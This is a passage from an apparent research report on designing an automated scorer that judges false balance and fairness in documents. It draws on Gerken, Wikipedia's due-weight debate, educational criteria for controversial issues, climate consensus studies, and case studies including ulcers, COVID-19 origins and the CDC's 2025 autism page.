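| Reliable Reporting | Report the most reliably based hypotheses, and avoid those that have no reliable basis |
| Inclusive Reliable Reporting | Favour the most reliably based hypotheses by indicating what kind of scientific justification each one has, and how strong it is |
| Epistemically Balanced Reporting | Report opposing hypotheses in a way that reflects the kind and strength of scientific justification behind each, or the lack of any |

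Favouring a hypothesis, in Gerken's sense, means presenting it in a way that should make the audience more likely to accept it. Balanced Reporting produces false balance because it forbids this even when one hypothesis has much better support than the other.

The simplest remedy would be to drop balance and keep only Reliable Reporting. Gerken thinks this goes too far, because reporters would have to ignore every hypothesis without a reliable basis. That would exclude new ideas nobody has tested yet, suspected drug side effects that researchers think unlikely but want to investigate, and good hypotheses from minority groups that lack the resources to test them. A ban on balance would also seem to rule out debunking, since a writer can't refute a myth without reporting it. And science depends on criticism from many points of view, so it would be odd for science reporting to exclude such criticism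 entirely.

Gerken's solution relies on three features of scientific justification. It comes in degrees, so reporters can compare the support for two hypotheses. Scientists can usually put it into words, so reporters can pass their reasons on to readers. And it is generally better than other kinds of justification, so an article that describes the support for each hypothesis will favour the stronger one without having to leave out the other.

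Inclusive Reliable Reporting drops the ban on weaker hypotheses but keeps the preference for stronger ones. It still conflicts with the part of Balanced Reporting that forbids favouring any side, so Gerken replaces that part to produce Epistemically Balanced Reporting. The two revised principles require nearly the same thing of an article that covers two hypotheses, so a rubric could treat them as one.

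Gerken's principle of Epistemically Balanced Reporting applies only to views that a report mentions. An article on plate tectonics needn't mention the idea that the earth is flat, but if it does, it should make clear that the idea has no remaining scientific justification. The simple rubric instead gives points for the mention itself. Under Gerken's principle, the vaccine explainer loses nothing by leaving out the case for a link, while the news report on global warming fails because it covers both sides and conceals the difference in their scientific support.

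Gerken also gives examples of good practice. A short CNN story called the link between the vaccine and autism a myth, explained that Wakefield had altered or misrepresented information about the 12 children in his study, and quoted a medical expert who pointed to 17 earlier studies in seven countries. A page from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia explains the reasoning in more detail. Some children will show their first signs of autism soon after the vaccine simply because of the age at which they receive it, so researchers have to compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones to find out whether the vaccine is responsible. Wakefield didn't do this. Both texts reach heavily one-sided conclusions but still tell readers what the other side's evidence was.

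He accepts that reporters can't always do this. They may not understand the evidence well enough to explain it or may have room only for the finding, and surprising findings attract more clicks than explanations of method. In such cases, he thinks it is often reasonable to favour the best-supported hypothesis. A rubric should make the same allowance, so that a two-line public health notice doesn't lose marks for not describing a clinical trial.

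A writer can also show readers how strong a view is by describing the evidence or by reporting how many experts accept it. Researchers have used the phrase "weight of evidence" for both, and Gerken cites a proposal by Sharon Dunwoody and Patrice Kohl to call the second "weight of experts". Gerken prefers describing the evidence, partly because readers may take a statement about consensus as a sign of the experts' political camp. He would have a reporter say that a claim rests on a randomised trial and explain simply why such trials are fairly strong evidence. He also cites experiments in which explanations of the greenhouse effect, or climate statistics, made participants more willing to accept that humans are causing global warming.

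This evidence is indirect, and Gerken says that nobody has yet tested his principles directly. He doesn't want to abolish statements of consensus, since a consensus usually indicates strong evidence, and explaining that evidence can show readers why experts agree. A rubric could reasonably give some credit to a document that says only that nearly all experts reject a view, and more to one that also explains why.

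Gerken's principle covers how to report opposing views but gives little guidance on what a writer must include, which is its main gap as a standard for scoring fairness. The campaign page among the test documents, for example, omits the main study supporting the opposing view, but it doesn't violate the principle because it never reports that view.

### Who decides how much weight a view is due?

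Wikipedia's rule of due weight requires articles to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with editors or the public doesn't count. When good sources are about evenly split, an article should describe both positions. A general article may leave out a tiny minority view entirely, so the article on the Earth doesn't discuss the modern belief that the Earth is flat. An article about the minority view itself can describe it at length, as long as it makes clear what most experts think.

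Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger thinks this rule has destroyed the site's neutrality. His essay *Revive the original neutrality policy* quotes his own January 2002 draft of the rule, under which articles should represent all sides fairly and never imply that any one is correct. The essay is part of his "Nine Theses on Wikipedia", which he released in September 2025, according to *Larry Sanger’s Nine Theses on Wikipedia, Ranked*.

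He objects mainly to the phrase "false balance". Calling the balance between A and B false, he argues, means declaring one true and the other false, which a neutral writer must not do. He also objects that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable and which views are significant, so an encyclopedia that settles those questions in advance has already taken a side. He thinks the best general rule is to give competing views equal space and let readers decide. He says this isn't relativism, because he believes there are many objective truths and only denies that it is an encyclopedia's job to announce them.

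Sanger's most relevant example is the theory that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He says that for the first few years Wikipedia's editors kept the theory out or labelled it a conspiracy theory, although mainstream scientists were openly discussing it by 2021. If so, the editors treated an open question as settled, and the rule of due weight made that easier.

Wikipedia's history only partly supports the claim that it abandoned neutrality. The original statement of its neutral point of view policy called for text that supporters and opponents could both accept, which fits Sanger's account. But it also conceded that some ideologues would never be satisfied and aimed to satisfy "essentially rational people", so editors already had to decide whose objections counted. *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, agrees with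 Sanger that the site has changed the meaning of "neutrality". It dates the campaign against "undue weight" to August 2005 and the use of "false balance" to August 2011, but says that Wikipedia accepted from the beginning that extreme minority views could reasonably get less attention.

Sanger has not persuaded Wikipedia's editors. The Signpost (2026) reports that they banned him on June 22, 2026 for canvassing, after he tried to recruit his followers to help change the rules. The ban concerned his methods, so it has no bearing on whether his argument is correct. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* replies that the existing rules already allow balanced articles on controversial topics, though writing them takes a lot of research and patience.

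Sanger is right that calling a balance false means taking a position on the evidence, and that a rule based on reliable sources is only as good as the choice of sources. The second point matters in practice for developers, because an annotator model that relies on a narrow set of outlets will treat their errors as facts and miss what they leave out.

Equal space isn't neutral either. The swap argument shows that it is appropriate for the minimum wage but misleading for vaccines, so a writer who uses it everywhere takes the position that every dispute is open. Sanger seems to recognize this problem. He would let an article report that astronomers regard the flat-earth theory as pseudoscience, and he likes the labels "majority view" and "minority view" because they can convey what a reader needs to know. He also accepts that space should sometimes follow the number of people on each side, though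 he calls this an imperfect solution. Each of these methods shows readers that two views have unequal support. However, even exact counts didn't fully protect participants in Koehler's experiments from being misled, so a label may not be enough to correct the impression that equal space creates.

### Can a scorer measure proportionality?

Due weight can be turned into a number. Take a question with two answers. Let *s* be the share of informed people who support one answer, and *f* the share of a document's favourable space that the answer gets, where favourable space means text that makes the case for a view. The gap is the difference between the two, ignoring the sign:

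gap = |*f* − *s*|

A gap of 0 means the document's space matches the support exactly. The gap is the same whichever of the two answers the scorer starts from.

| Support for the majority view | Equal space | Only the majority view | Only the minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

On the 97% question, equal space gives the majority view 50% of the favourable space when its support would justify 97%, a gap of 0.47. A document that argues only for the majority view has a gap of 0.03. On the 55% question, equal space does better, with a gap of 0.05 compared with 0.45 for the one-sided document. The two approaches tie at 75% support, where each has a gap of 0.25. Above that level, a document that argues only for the majority view comes closer to due weight than one that splits its space evenly.

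This is already better than the simple rubric, which would rank equal space first in both rows. The measure also works for more than two views if the scorer adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. For example, if three views have 60%, 30% and 10% support, giving each a third of the space produces a gap of about 0.27.

But the measure has serious flaws, and the worst is that it counts opinions instead of weighing evidence. Nearly everyone in a field may accept a claim that rests on a few weak studies, and researchers may take years to accept the result of a good new experiment. The score also depends on whose opinions the scorer counts. A view that 97% of climate scientists hold may have far less support among voters, and Sanger points out that the majority view changes with the reference group. On a question of values, such as how much people today owe to future generations,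 it isn't clear that the level of support in any group should decide how much space a view gets.

Headcounts are the right standard when the subject is what people think. One experiment in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) examines whether a summary proportionally represents 75 comments by residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, on how to improve their city. When the researchers labelled the comments by topic, the summary appeared unbalanced. Two of the mathematical methods they tried also detected the imbalance, while another missed it. Unlike a summary of vaccine research, a summary like this should reflect how many residents want each thing, whether or not they are right to want it.

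Another flaw is that an article can score worse for explaining the view it rebuts. Suppose a 1,000-word article spends 300 words explaining Wakefield's case accurately and 700 words rebutting it. If the scorer counts those 300 words as favourable to his view, the article has a gap of 0.27 on a 97% question. An article that only asserts that the vaccine is safe has a gap of 0.03, although its readers learn much less. The scorer could decide not to count text that sets up a rebuttal as favourable. But a good rebuttal states the other side's case in terms its supporters would accept, and that passage looks just like advocacy until the reader reaches the reply. The annotators in Habernal and Gurevych's study could barely agree on where rebuttals were, so an automatic count of favourable words would probably be unreliable too.

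The measure also doesn't account for what the words say or where they appear. A writer who gives the minority view 3% of the space, and fills it with a foolish argument that nobody has made, still gets a perfect gap of 0. A headline that casts doubt on a vaccine counts as only a few words, even if many people read nothing else.

A developer could still use the gap as a rough check on a scorer. If documents that split their space evenly keep outscoring one-sided ones on questions where support is close to 97%, something is wrong with the rubric. For scoring individual documents, it would be better to ask the annotator whether a reader would come away with an accurate idea of how well supported each view is. Under that standard, a long, faithful rebuttal and a short explainer that never mentions the other side both score well, while the evenly split report on global warming scores badly.

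## How can a scorer tell a settled claim from an open question?

An annotator model needs to know which claims are settled to judge whether a document gives readers an accurate idea of the support for each view. Teachers face much the same problem when they decide whether to teach pupils an answer or let them debate the question. Philosophers of education have debated since the 1970s which issues teachers should present as open, and their tests for deciding this are the most developed ones a scorer can use.

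### Three tests for an open question

According to Bertucio's *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (2016), Charles Bailey proposed the simplest test in 1971. Robert Dearden rejected it and offered another, which Michael Hand defended in a much-discussed 2008 article. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy added a third in their 2015 book *The Political Classroom*.

| Test | A question is open when |
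|---|---|
| Behavioural criterion (Bailey) | A number of people actually disagree about it |
| Epistemic criterion (Dearden, Hand) | People can hold contrary views on it without going against reason |
| Politically authentic criterion (Hess and McAvoy) | It has traction in politics, for example on ballots, in courts, in party platforms, in legislatures or in political movements |

The epistemic criterion depends on what "reason" means. In *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards* (2019), Hand calls a disagreement reasonable when the available evidence and arguments are compatible with more than one conclusion. Two intelligent, well-meaning people can therefore have an unreasonable disagreement if one of them has made a mistake.

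Hand also discussed and rejected a "political criterion", which is easy to confuse with Hess and McAvoy's. As Anders and Shudak (2016) explain in *Criteria for Controversy*, the criterion Hand rejected treats a moral question as open when the public values of a liberal democracy don't entail an answer. Hess and McAvoy ask whether people are fighting over the question in politics, whatever those values entail.

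### The tests on four cases

The three tests give different answers on some simple cases.

| Case | Behavioural | Epistemic | Politically authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Holocaust happen? | Open | Settled | Settled in most countries |
| Are humans causing global warming? | Open | Settled | Open in the United States |
| Which climate policy is best? | Open | Open | Open |
| Was slavery wrong? | Open, if a few defenders are enough | Settled | Settled now, but open in the United States in 1850 |

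Bailey's behavioural criterion wrongly counts the Holocaust as an open question because some people deny that it happened. In a 2014 case that Hess and McAvoy discuss and Bertucio mentions, a California school asked 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust was real or was propaganda invented for political and financial gain. The criterion would allow that assignment. Dearden complained that it reduces what is true to what some group regards as true. A scorer that used it would treat almost everything as open, since somebody on the web denies almost any claim.

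The politically authentic criterion works better on the Holocaust, but it treats global warming as an open question because American politicians still dispute it. According to *Engaging controversy in the classroom* (Jordan, 2021), Hess and McAvoy reject that result because they think a teacher who presents a settled factual question as open encourages students to take seriously evidence known to be false. They recommend relying on climate scientists instead. So even the criterion's supporters don't use it alone on questions of fact.

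Hess and McAvoy, in *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, prefer it to the epistemic criterion for policy questions because they want students to understand the political world they live in and to deliberate fairly about its actual disputes. They object that the epistemic criterion sets a much higher standard than public debate does and would exclude important issues. For example, a teacher whose state is about to vote on same-sex marriage doesn't prepare students for politics by telling them that there is one right answer.

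In *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson replies that a teacher can hold a lively discussion on a settled question while still aiming for students to reach the right answer and understand why it is right. Whether or not Tillson is right, Hess and McAvoy's main reason for following politics doesn't apply to a scorer, because a scorer isn't preparing anyone to vote. Political traction still helps a scorer find the claims that need the most careful checking.

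The political test gives the right answer on slavery today, but only because nobody campaigns to bring slavery back, which is a bad reason. In 1850 slavery was disputed in American courts, legislatures and party platforms, so the same test would have classed its wrongness as an open question. Only the epistemic criterion gives a sensible answer in all four cases, provided that reason can settle moral questions.

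### Hand's argument and the replies to it

Hand's case for the epistemic criterion has four steps. Anders and Shudak set out the first, second and fourth, and Bertucio quotes the third from Hand's article.

1. The central aim of education is to make students able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. Teachers should therefore show students the evidence for a claim, help them assess it, and encourage them to accept the claim if, and only if, the evidence is good enough.
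3. A teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree gives students the message that agreement, and not evidence or argument, is what justifies a belief.
4. Teachers should therefore present as open exactly those questions on which contrary views are not contrary to reason.

In *When to teach for belief*, Tillson (2017) points out that "exactly" combines two demands. Teachers must promote a view when the evidence for it is decisive, and must not when it isn't. He thinks Hand's arguments support neither demand.

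Jordan adopts an objection to the first from Warnick and Smith, in *The Controversy Over Controversies*. If a maths teacher sets a problem without giving the answer, students correctly conclude that the teacher wants them to work it out, not that it has no answer or that reason is unimportant. Jordan notes that a history teacher might likewise stage a debate on a closed question without expecting anybody to end up on the wrong side. A worksheet for that debate would give both sides equal space without misleading its readers, so a scorer shouldn't mark it down as false balance.

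Hand supported the second demand by arguing that if a claim isn't known to be true, a teacher can get students to believe it only by non-rational means, unless they regard the teacher as an authority on it. Tillson replies that evidence may make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. Hand himself thinks many religious beliefs are like this. A teacher could then persuade students by giving them honest reasons for the belief. The same reply is also a defense of one-sided writing on open questions, because an essay can argue for one reasonable view using only fair arguments.

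Tillson nevertheless keeps a narrower version of the epistemic criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, those on which being wrong, undecided or uninformed is harmful. His main example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. If only doctors knew this and never told smokers, they would be failing morally, whatever the effect on anyone's reasoning skills. This is a better foundation for a fairness rubric than Hand's, since the developer worries that readers and models trained on the documents will end up with false beliefs. It also suggests taking more care over the status of claims about vaccines than of claims about who wrote a minor Elizabethan play, because mistakes about vaccines do more harm.

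### Can moral questions be settled?

In *What is a controversial issue?*, Trevor Cooling (2012) argues that the epistemic criterion relies too heavily on reason being decisive and neglects fairness. He proposes a "diversity criterion" instead. He was answering Hand's *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?*, which applied the epistemic criterion to whether homosexual acts are morally acceptable. Hand concluded that the question isn't open because moral objections to such acts are rationally indefensible. He also thought it unreasonable to rest a moral argument on the authority of scripture. The two continued the exchange in 2014, when Cooling wrote in *The Epistemic Criterion* that Hand had misunderstood his intention.

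Bertucio finds the epistemic criterion convincing in theory but doubts that anyone can currently apply it to moral questions. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, he argues that people in moral debates start from premises so different that they have no shared way to compare their arguments. Calling a moral question closed then only expresses the speaker's preferences, and in practice the majority, or the loudest, will decide. Dearden had noticed a related problem, that serious people can disagree about whether a question is open as well as about its answer, and he had no procedure for resolving such disagreements.

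Hand argues that disagreement about morality "does not go all the way down". He thinks a decisive argument supports some basic standards, including that people should not kill, cause harm or steal, and should treat others fairly and keep promises. The argument is that people have limited sympathy for each other, are roughly equal in power and must share scarce resources, so their cooperation tends to break down without such standards. He leaves many other moral questions open.

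Slavery violates several of these standards at once, which supports treating its wrongness as settled. But the argument assumes rough equality, and slaveholders had far more power than the people they enslaved. Critics have long said that arguments of this type protect the vulnerable poorly. Hand thinks they can protect weaker people, and he allows that other kinds of moral argument may succeed too. The wrongness of slavery is surely more certain than any theory of why it is wrong, so a scorer needn't choose a theory before calling it settled.

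Hand hasn't changed his mind. In *Revisited* (2025), he surveys the objections to his 2008 article and argues that one of them, which he calls the "value worry", fails. The people who have thought hardest about the dispute still disagree, so a scorer has good reason to keep its list of settled moral claims short.

A scorer could also mistake a confident answer for a settled question. Xin (2026), in *Not up for debate*, observes that people who agree on an answer may still disagree about whether the question is settled. She writes about disputes over which speakers universities should host, and discusses "tipping" issues, which move between being open and closed. An annotator model that strongly favours one side of an abortion debate could easily classify the question as closed, and then give a low score to every article that treats the other side respectfully.

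### Why should the scorer judge claims and not topics?

A topic such as climate change contains both settled and open questions, so the topic as a whole is neither. Learning Forward's *Learning to teach controversial issues* (2022) separates controversial topics, which are broad subjects, from controversial issues, which are specific questions under debate. DemocracyReady NY's *White Paper on Discussing Controversial Issues* cites Hess and McAvoy's distinction between empirical questions, which evidence can answer, and policy questions. Either kind can be open or closed. The effect of fossil fuels on the climate is a closed empirical question, and whether women should have the vote is a closed policy question.

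Suppose a newspaper editorial makes four claims:

- Humans have caused most of the warming since 1950.
- A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars.
- Warming made last summer's heatwave twice as likely.
- The country should adopt a carbon tax next year.

The first claim is settled, so the editorial doesn't need to include a case against it. Economists largely agree on the second, as the panel in Koehler's experiment did, but that doesn't rule out reasonable doubt about a particular country's tax. Whether the third is settled depends on what researchers have found about that heatwave. The fourth is open, partly because it involves values.

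The scorer should identify the document's main claims, decide whether each one is settled or open, and then look at how the document treats opposing views on each. Consider an editorial that argues for a carbon tax because humans are warming the planet. If the scorer labels the whole topic settled, the editorial can ignore every objection to the tax without losing points. If the scorer labels the whole topic open, the editorial loses points for not including people who deny that humans are warming the planet.

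Small changes in wording can affect whether a claim is settled. "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" is settled, but "vaccines are safe" is too vague to settle, since a vaccine can be safe for most people and dangerous for someone with a particular allergy. The scorer also has to find claims that the writer only implies. Nearly half of the writers in Habernal and Gurevych's study never stated their main claim.

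### How do researchers measure a consensus?

A scorer usually can't weigh the evidence itself, so it needs a proxy, such as expert agreement. Anders and Shudak propose expert agreement as a test in its own right, and count a question as open if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields can't agree. Tillson also recommends deferring to experts whose agreement rests on evidence. Hand objects to treating agreement as a reason for belief, but that objection doesn't rule out deferring to experts who agree because of the evidence.

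The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Epistemic Criterion* quotes a looser version from the philosopher Emily Robertson, who calls a question controversial when the best answer hasn't yet satisfied "the majority of informed persons". Taken literally, this makes it too easy for a claim to count as settled. If 55% of economists accept a claim about the minimum wage, it qualifies, even though the other 45% may have good reasons for their doubts.

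The best-known measurements of scientific consensus concern the cause of global warming. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues searched a database for papers from 1991 to 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers read 11,944 abstracts and rated whether each endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming.

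| Position in the abstract | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|
| Endorsed human-caused warming | 32.6% |
| Took no position | 66.4% |
| Rejected human-caused warming | 0.7% |
| Was uncertain about the cause | 0.3% |

Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human causation. The researchers also asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. The authors rated 2,142 papers, and 97.2% of those that took a position endorsed human causation.

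Research papers often take no position on basic points. A paper on how warming affects frogs, for example, doesn't need to discuss what causes the warming. Critics objected to leaving out the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position, but when authors rated their full papers, only about 36% of the papers took no position, which suggests that many abstracts omitted the point.

David Legates and colleagues raised a better objection. Cook's team counted an abstract as an endorsement if it said or implied that humans contribute to global warming, even if it didn't say how much. Legates and colleagues found that only 41 abstracts, or 0.3%, explicitly endorsed the stronger claim that humans caused most of the warming since 1950. So the 97% figure on its own supports a weaker claim than people often attach to it. The low count doesn't show that the other authors doubted the stronger claim, since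 few abstracts have reason to put a number on the human share. A scorer that stores a consensus figure should store the exact claim alongside it.

The economist Richard Tol argued that the volunteers made enough rating errors to reduce the true figure to about 91%. Cook and colleagues replied that his correction implied that hundreds of papers rejected human causation, though nobody had found them. The volunteers came from a website devoted to rebutting climate sceptics, which could have biased them, but when researchers rated their own papers, the result was nearly the same.

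Surveys avoid the problem of guessing what an abstract implies, but the result depends on who counts as an expert. In *Consensus on consensus* (2016), Cook and researchers from several earlier studies compared their results and found that 90% to 100% of publishing climate scientists agreed that humans are causing recent warming. Agreement rose with expertise in climate science. In a 2009 survey, 97% of actively publishing climate specialists said that human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures, compared with 47% of economic geologists. A scorer that asked what scientists think without naming the field could get either figure.

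Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) updated the count in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature*. They found 88,125 climate papers published since 2012, drew a random sample of 3,000 and removed those that weren't about climate, which left 2,718. Only four were sceptical of human causation. The disputed choice of whether to count papers that took no position as part of the consensus makes almost no difference here. Consensus is 99.85% if they are included and 99.6% if they are not, because 892 papers endorsed human causation and four rejected it.

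All of these studies count opinions or papers, so they can't show that the evidence is strong. Their figures are convincing partly because physical evidence independently supports the same conclusions. Researchers have made such counts for only a few claims, mostly ones that had become political, so a scorer can't look up a percentage for most claims it reads.

### What can an automated scorer rely on?

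The easiest source to use is the annotator model's existing knowledge. This is probably enough for the shape of the earth or the MMR vaccine, on which good sources overwhelmingly agree. It is less reliable on specialised or recent questions, and it may include errors absorbed from the sort of web text the model is supposed to judge.

A model may also give the right answer but misjudge how sure the experts are. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) gave language models statements from IPCC reports and asked which confidence level the experts had assigned, from low to very high. The best accuracy was 47%, and the models consistently overrated confidence in statements that the experts had rated low or medium. Those models are now very old, so the accuracy figure is a poor guide to current ones. Overconfidence is still worth testing for, because an overconfident annotator would treat open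 questions as settled and mark down documents that discuss them fairly.

A developer could instead have the annotator search for systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a question. This would keep the annotator up to date and let a person check its sources. But a search may return a weak review or one that answers a slightly different question, and there may be no review. Searching for every claim in billions of documents would also cost far more than having a large model read each document once, which is already too expensive at that scale. Retrieval makes more sense for labeling the smaller set of documents used to train a classifier.

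A scorer can also consult assessments by scientific bodies. The IPCC's are unusually useful because they state how confident the experts are in each finding. Most subjects have nothing similar, and official bodies can be slow, mistaken or subject to political pressure. Jordan cites a report by the journalist David Zweig that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention relied on a flawed study when it recommended masks in schools. Official recommendations usually combine a finding with a judgement about benefits and drawbacks, so a scorer should treat only the finding as evidence of a consensus.

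The most transparent source would be a maintained list of settled claims, each with exact wording, supporting sources and the date by which the evidence had settled it. Anyone could inspect the list and challenge an entry. However, it would cover only a tiny share of the claims on the web, and its maintainers could bring their own politics to it. Matching entries to sentences is also difficult, since an entry on whether humans cause warming shouldn't match a sentence about whether humans caused a particular flood.

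These sources fail in different ways, so it helps to combine them. A developer could use a list for common and high-stakes claims, and have the annotator judge the rest from its own knowledge, with a search when the answer matters. If the sources disagree, or the annotator isn't confident, it should record the claim's status as uncertain. If it had to choose between settled and open, it would record some wrong guesses as if it were confident in them.

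### What if the claim was settled after the document was written?

Dearden defined reason in terms of the knowledge and methods of testing that people have at a given time. He pointed out that people could once legitimately disagree about the far side of the moon, but that on many points they no longer can. On this view, whether a claim is settled can change over time, so a scorer's label for it should be dated.

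The IPCC's statements on the human influence on the climate show how gradual the change can be.

| Year of report | What the IPCC concluded |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years |
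| 2007 | The same conclusion was very likely |
| 2013 | Humans were extremely likely to have been the dominant cause since the mid-20th century |
| 2021 | It was unequivocal that humans had warmed the climate |

A balanced news story on the cause of warming was defensible in 1990, but the same story would have been misleading in 2021. A scorer that applies today's consensus to both would penalize the 1990 reporter for not knowing what was established later.

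The developer still has a reason to care about the old story, because a model may learn outdated science from it. A separate label for outdated content would handle this better than a low fairness score, since the problem is the story's age rather than its fairness. Giving old documents low fairness scores could also remove much of the historical record of how scientists came to agree.

Finding the date is often difficult. Many web pages don't have one, and the date a page was collected may be decades after it was written. A site can also republish an old article under a new date. The annotator can look for clues, such as the latest event the text mentions, but should mark the date as unknown when there are none.

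A document's date shouldn't excuse everything in it, so a scorer should judge it by the evidence and argument available when it was written, including what its writer chose to ignore. Bertucio worries that Dearden's definition makes an age's prevailing moral reasoning the standard of reason, however poor that reasoning is. Many white Americans reading a pamphlet defending slavery in 1850 would have called the question open, but enslaved people and abolitionists had already described what slavery did and argued against it. Tillson cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that legislators found slavery easier to uphold because knowledge of its indignities didn't reach them. In 1990, by contrast, nobody yet had the measurements that would settle the cause of global warming.

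## How should a document that disputes a consensus be scored?

A rubric based on the evidence lets the vaccine explainer leave out the case for a link with autism. The scientist in the sixth test document has less freedom to leave out the other side, because the essay argues against a consensus. A careless annotator could mark the essay down simply for dissenting. That would be a serious mistake, because a consensus is sometimes wrong, and people sometimes announce one before the evidence exists.

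### How doctors changed their minds about ulcers

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, often brought on by stress. Drugs that reduced acid did heal ulcers, although the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them. A large 1954 study had searched stomach tissue for bacteria and found none, and many doctors assumed that bacteria couldn't survive there.

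Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the physician Barry Marshall, suspected that a bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori* caused ulcers. In 1984 they reported a study of 100 patients in which nearly all of those with ulcers had the bacteria. This was weak evidence that the bacteria caused ulcers, since damaged stomachs might have been easier to colonise, and they concluded only that the bacteria might be an important factor. Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria and got an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer.

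Clinical trials provided much stronger evidence. In a 1993 Austrian trial, ulcers returned within a year in 8% of the patients who took antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug, compared with 86% of those who took the drug with a placebo. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The doctors who doubted the idea in 1984 had decent reasons, although people often portray them as stubborn. The profession accepted it within about a decade, as trial results came in. A scorer reading the 1984 paper couldn't have known that its idea would win, but could have seen that Marshall and Warren described what they had found and claimed little more.

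### Two verdicts that came before the evidence

In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. Its experts thought the virus spread mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground. At that point they had little direct evidence of airborne spread, but also little evidence against it. That July, 239 scientists backed an appeal to take airborne spread seriously. The appeal cited a restaurant in China where people at neighbouring tables had caught the virus, although video showed no contact between the groups. The WHO gradually changed its advice, and by the end of 2021 it was describing the virus as airborne.

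The possibility of a laboratory origin had a similar start. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in the *Lancet* that condemned suggestions of a non-natural origin as conspiracy theories. The virus's genome gave some reason to doubt that anyone had engineered it, but much less reason to doubt that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory by accident. Nobody had found the animal source or inspected the records of the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The statement's organiser ran a group that had funded research at the institute, a link the *Lancet* disclosed only in 2021.

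In May 2021, 18 scientists argued in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable explanations for COVID-19. Later studies of the earliest cases, which clustered around a market in Wuhan, strengthened the case for a natural origin. In June 2025 a WHO expert group also leaned towards a natural origin, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China hadn't shared the necessary information. Those who dismissed a laboratory origin early may therefore have been right about the answer, but they were wrong to treat the question as closed.

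These cases call for different remedies. Doctors had a real consensus on ulcers, backed by some evidence, and better evidence later overturned it. A scorer in 1984 could only have recorded that consensus and stayed ready to update. The two COVID-19 questions should have been labelled "open" in early 2020, and a scorer could have discovered this by checking what evidence, if any, supported the confident statements.

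All three cases are famous because the dissenters turned out to be right, or at least to have a point. Nobody keeps a comparable list of failed challenges, so the cases show that a consensus can be wrong but not how often. A scorer that learned from them to favour dissenters would probably make many more mistakes than it fixed.

### What happened to the CDC's page on autism

Official statements can also change without any new evidence. On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its web page on vaccines and autism. Truthout's *3 of RFK Jr.’s Favorite Anti-Vax Studies Are Being Retracted or Scrutinized* quotes the old text, which stated that studies had shown no link. The new page, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, describes the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not evidence-based", on the grounds that studies haven't ruled out the possibility that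 infant vaccines cause autism.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the New York Times that he personally ordered the change. KFF Health News also quotes the head of a group of current and former health officials as saying that nobody had asked the CDC's own developmental disability group for input.

The page has a point about some vaccines. It quotes official reviews from 2012 to 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Researchers have tested the claim that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism far more directly than the claim that no infant vaccine does. But the page also casts doubt on the MMR research, even though it reports that reviewers rated the evidence against a link as strong.

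Scientists objected mainly to the standard of proof. In *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, from the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, the Danish epidemiologist Anders Hviid calls it a reversal of the burden of proof. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, so by this standard no vaccine, food or medicine could count as safe. Researchers have also looked for a link between autism and most infant vaccines in some way, for example by testing ingredients that several of them share. The American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people, none of which supports a link.

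A WHO expert committee met eight days after the change. It reviewed 31 studies from 2010 to 2025 and again found no evidence that vaccines cause autism, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. Kennedy had meanwhile started his own search for the causes of autism, but by August 2026 it had produced no evidence against vaccines, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

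The page has changed very little since. It still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", followed by an asterisk. According to the CDC's footnote in April 2026, the heading remained only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a physician whose vote Kennedy had needed to become health secretary.

In July, while Cassidy was deciding whether to back a new CDC director, the health department replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists haven't identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called this a sign of good faith (Owermohle, *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website*, 2026). Three days later he conceded on television that the revised page was not a good-faith attempt to stop misinformation (Mother Jones, *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again*, 2026). The Senate confirmed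 the director in August, and Cassidy said talks about the page would continue (Owermohle and Dillinger, *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC’s first official director in a year*, 2026).

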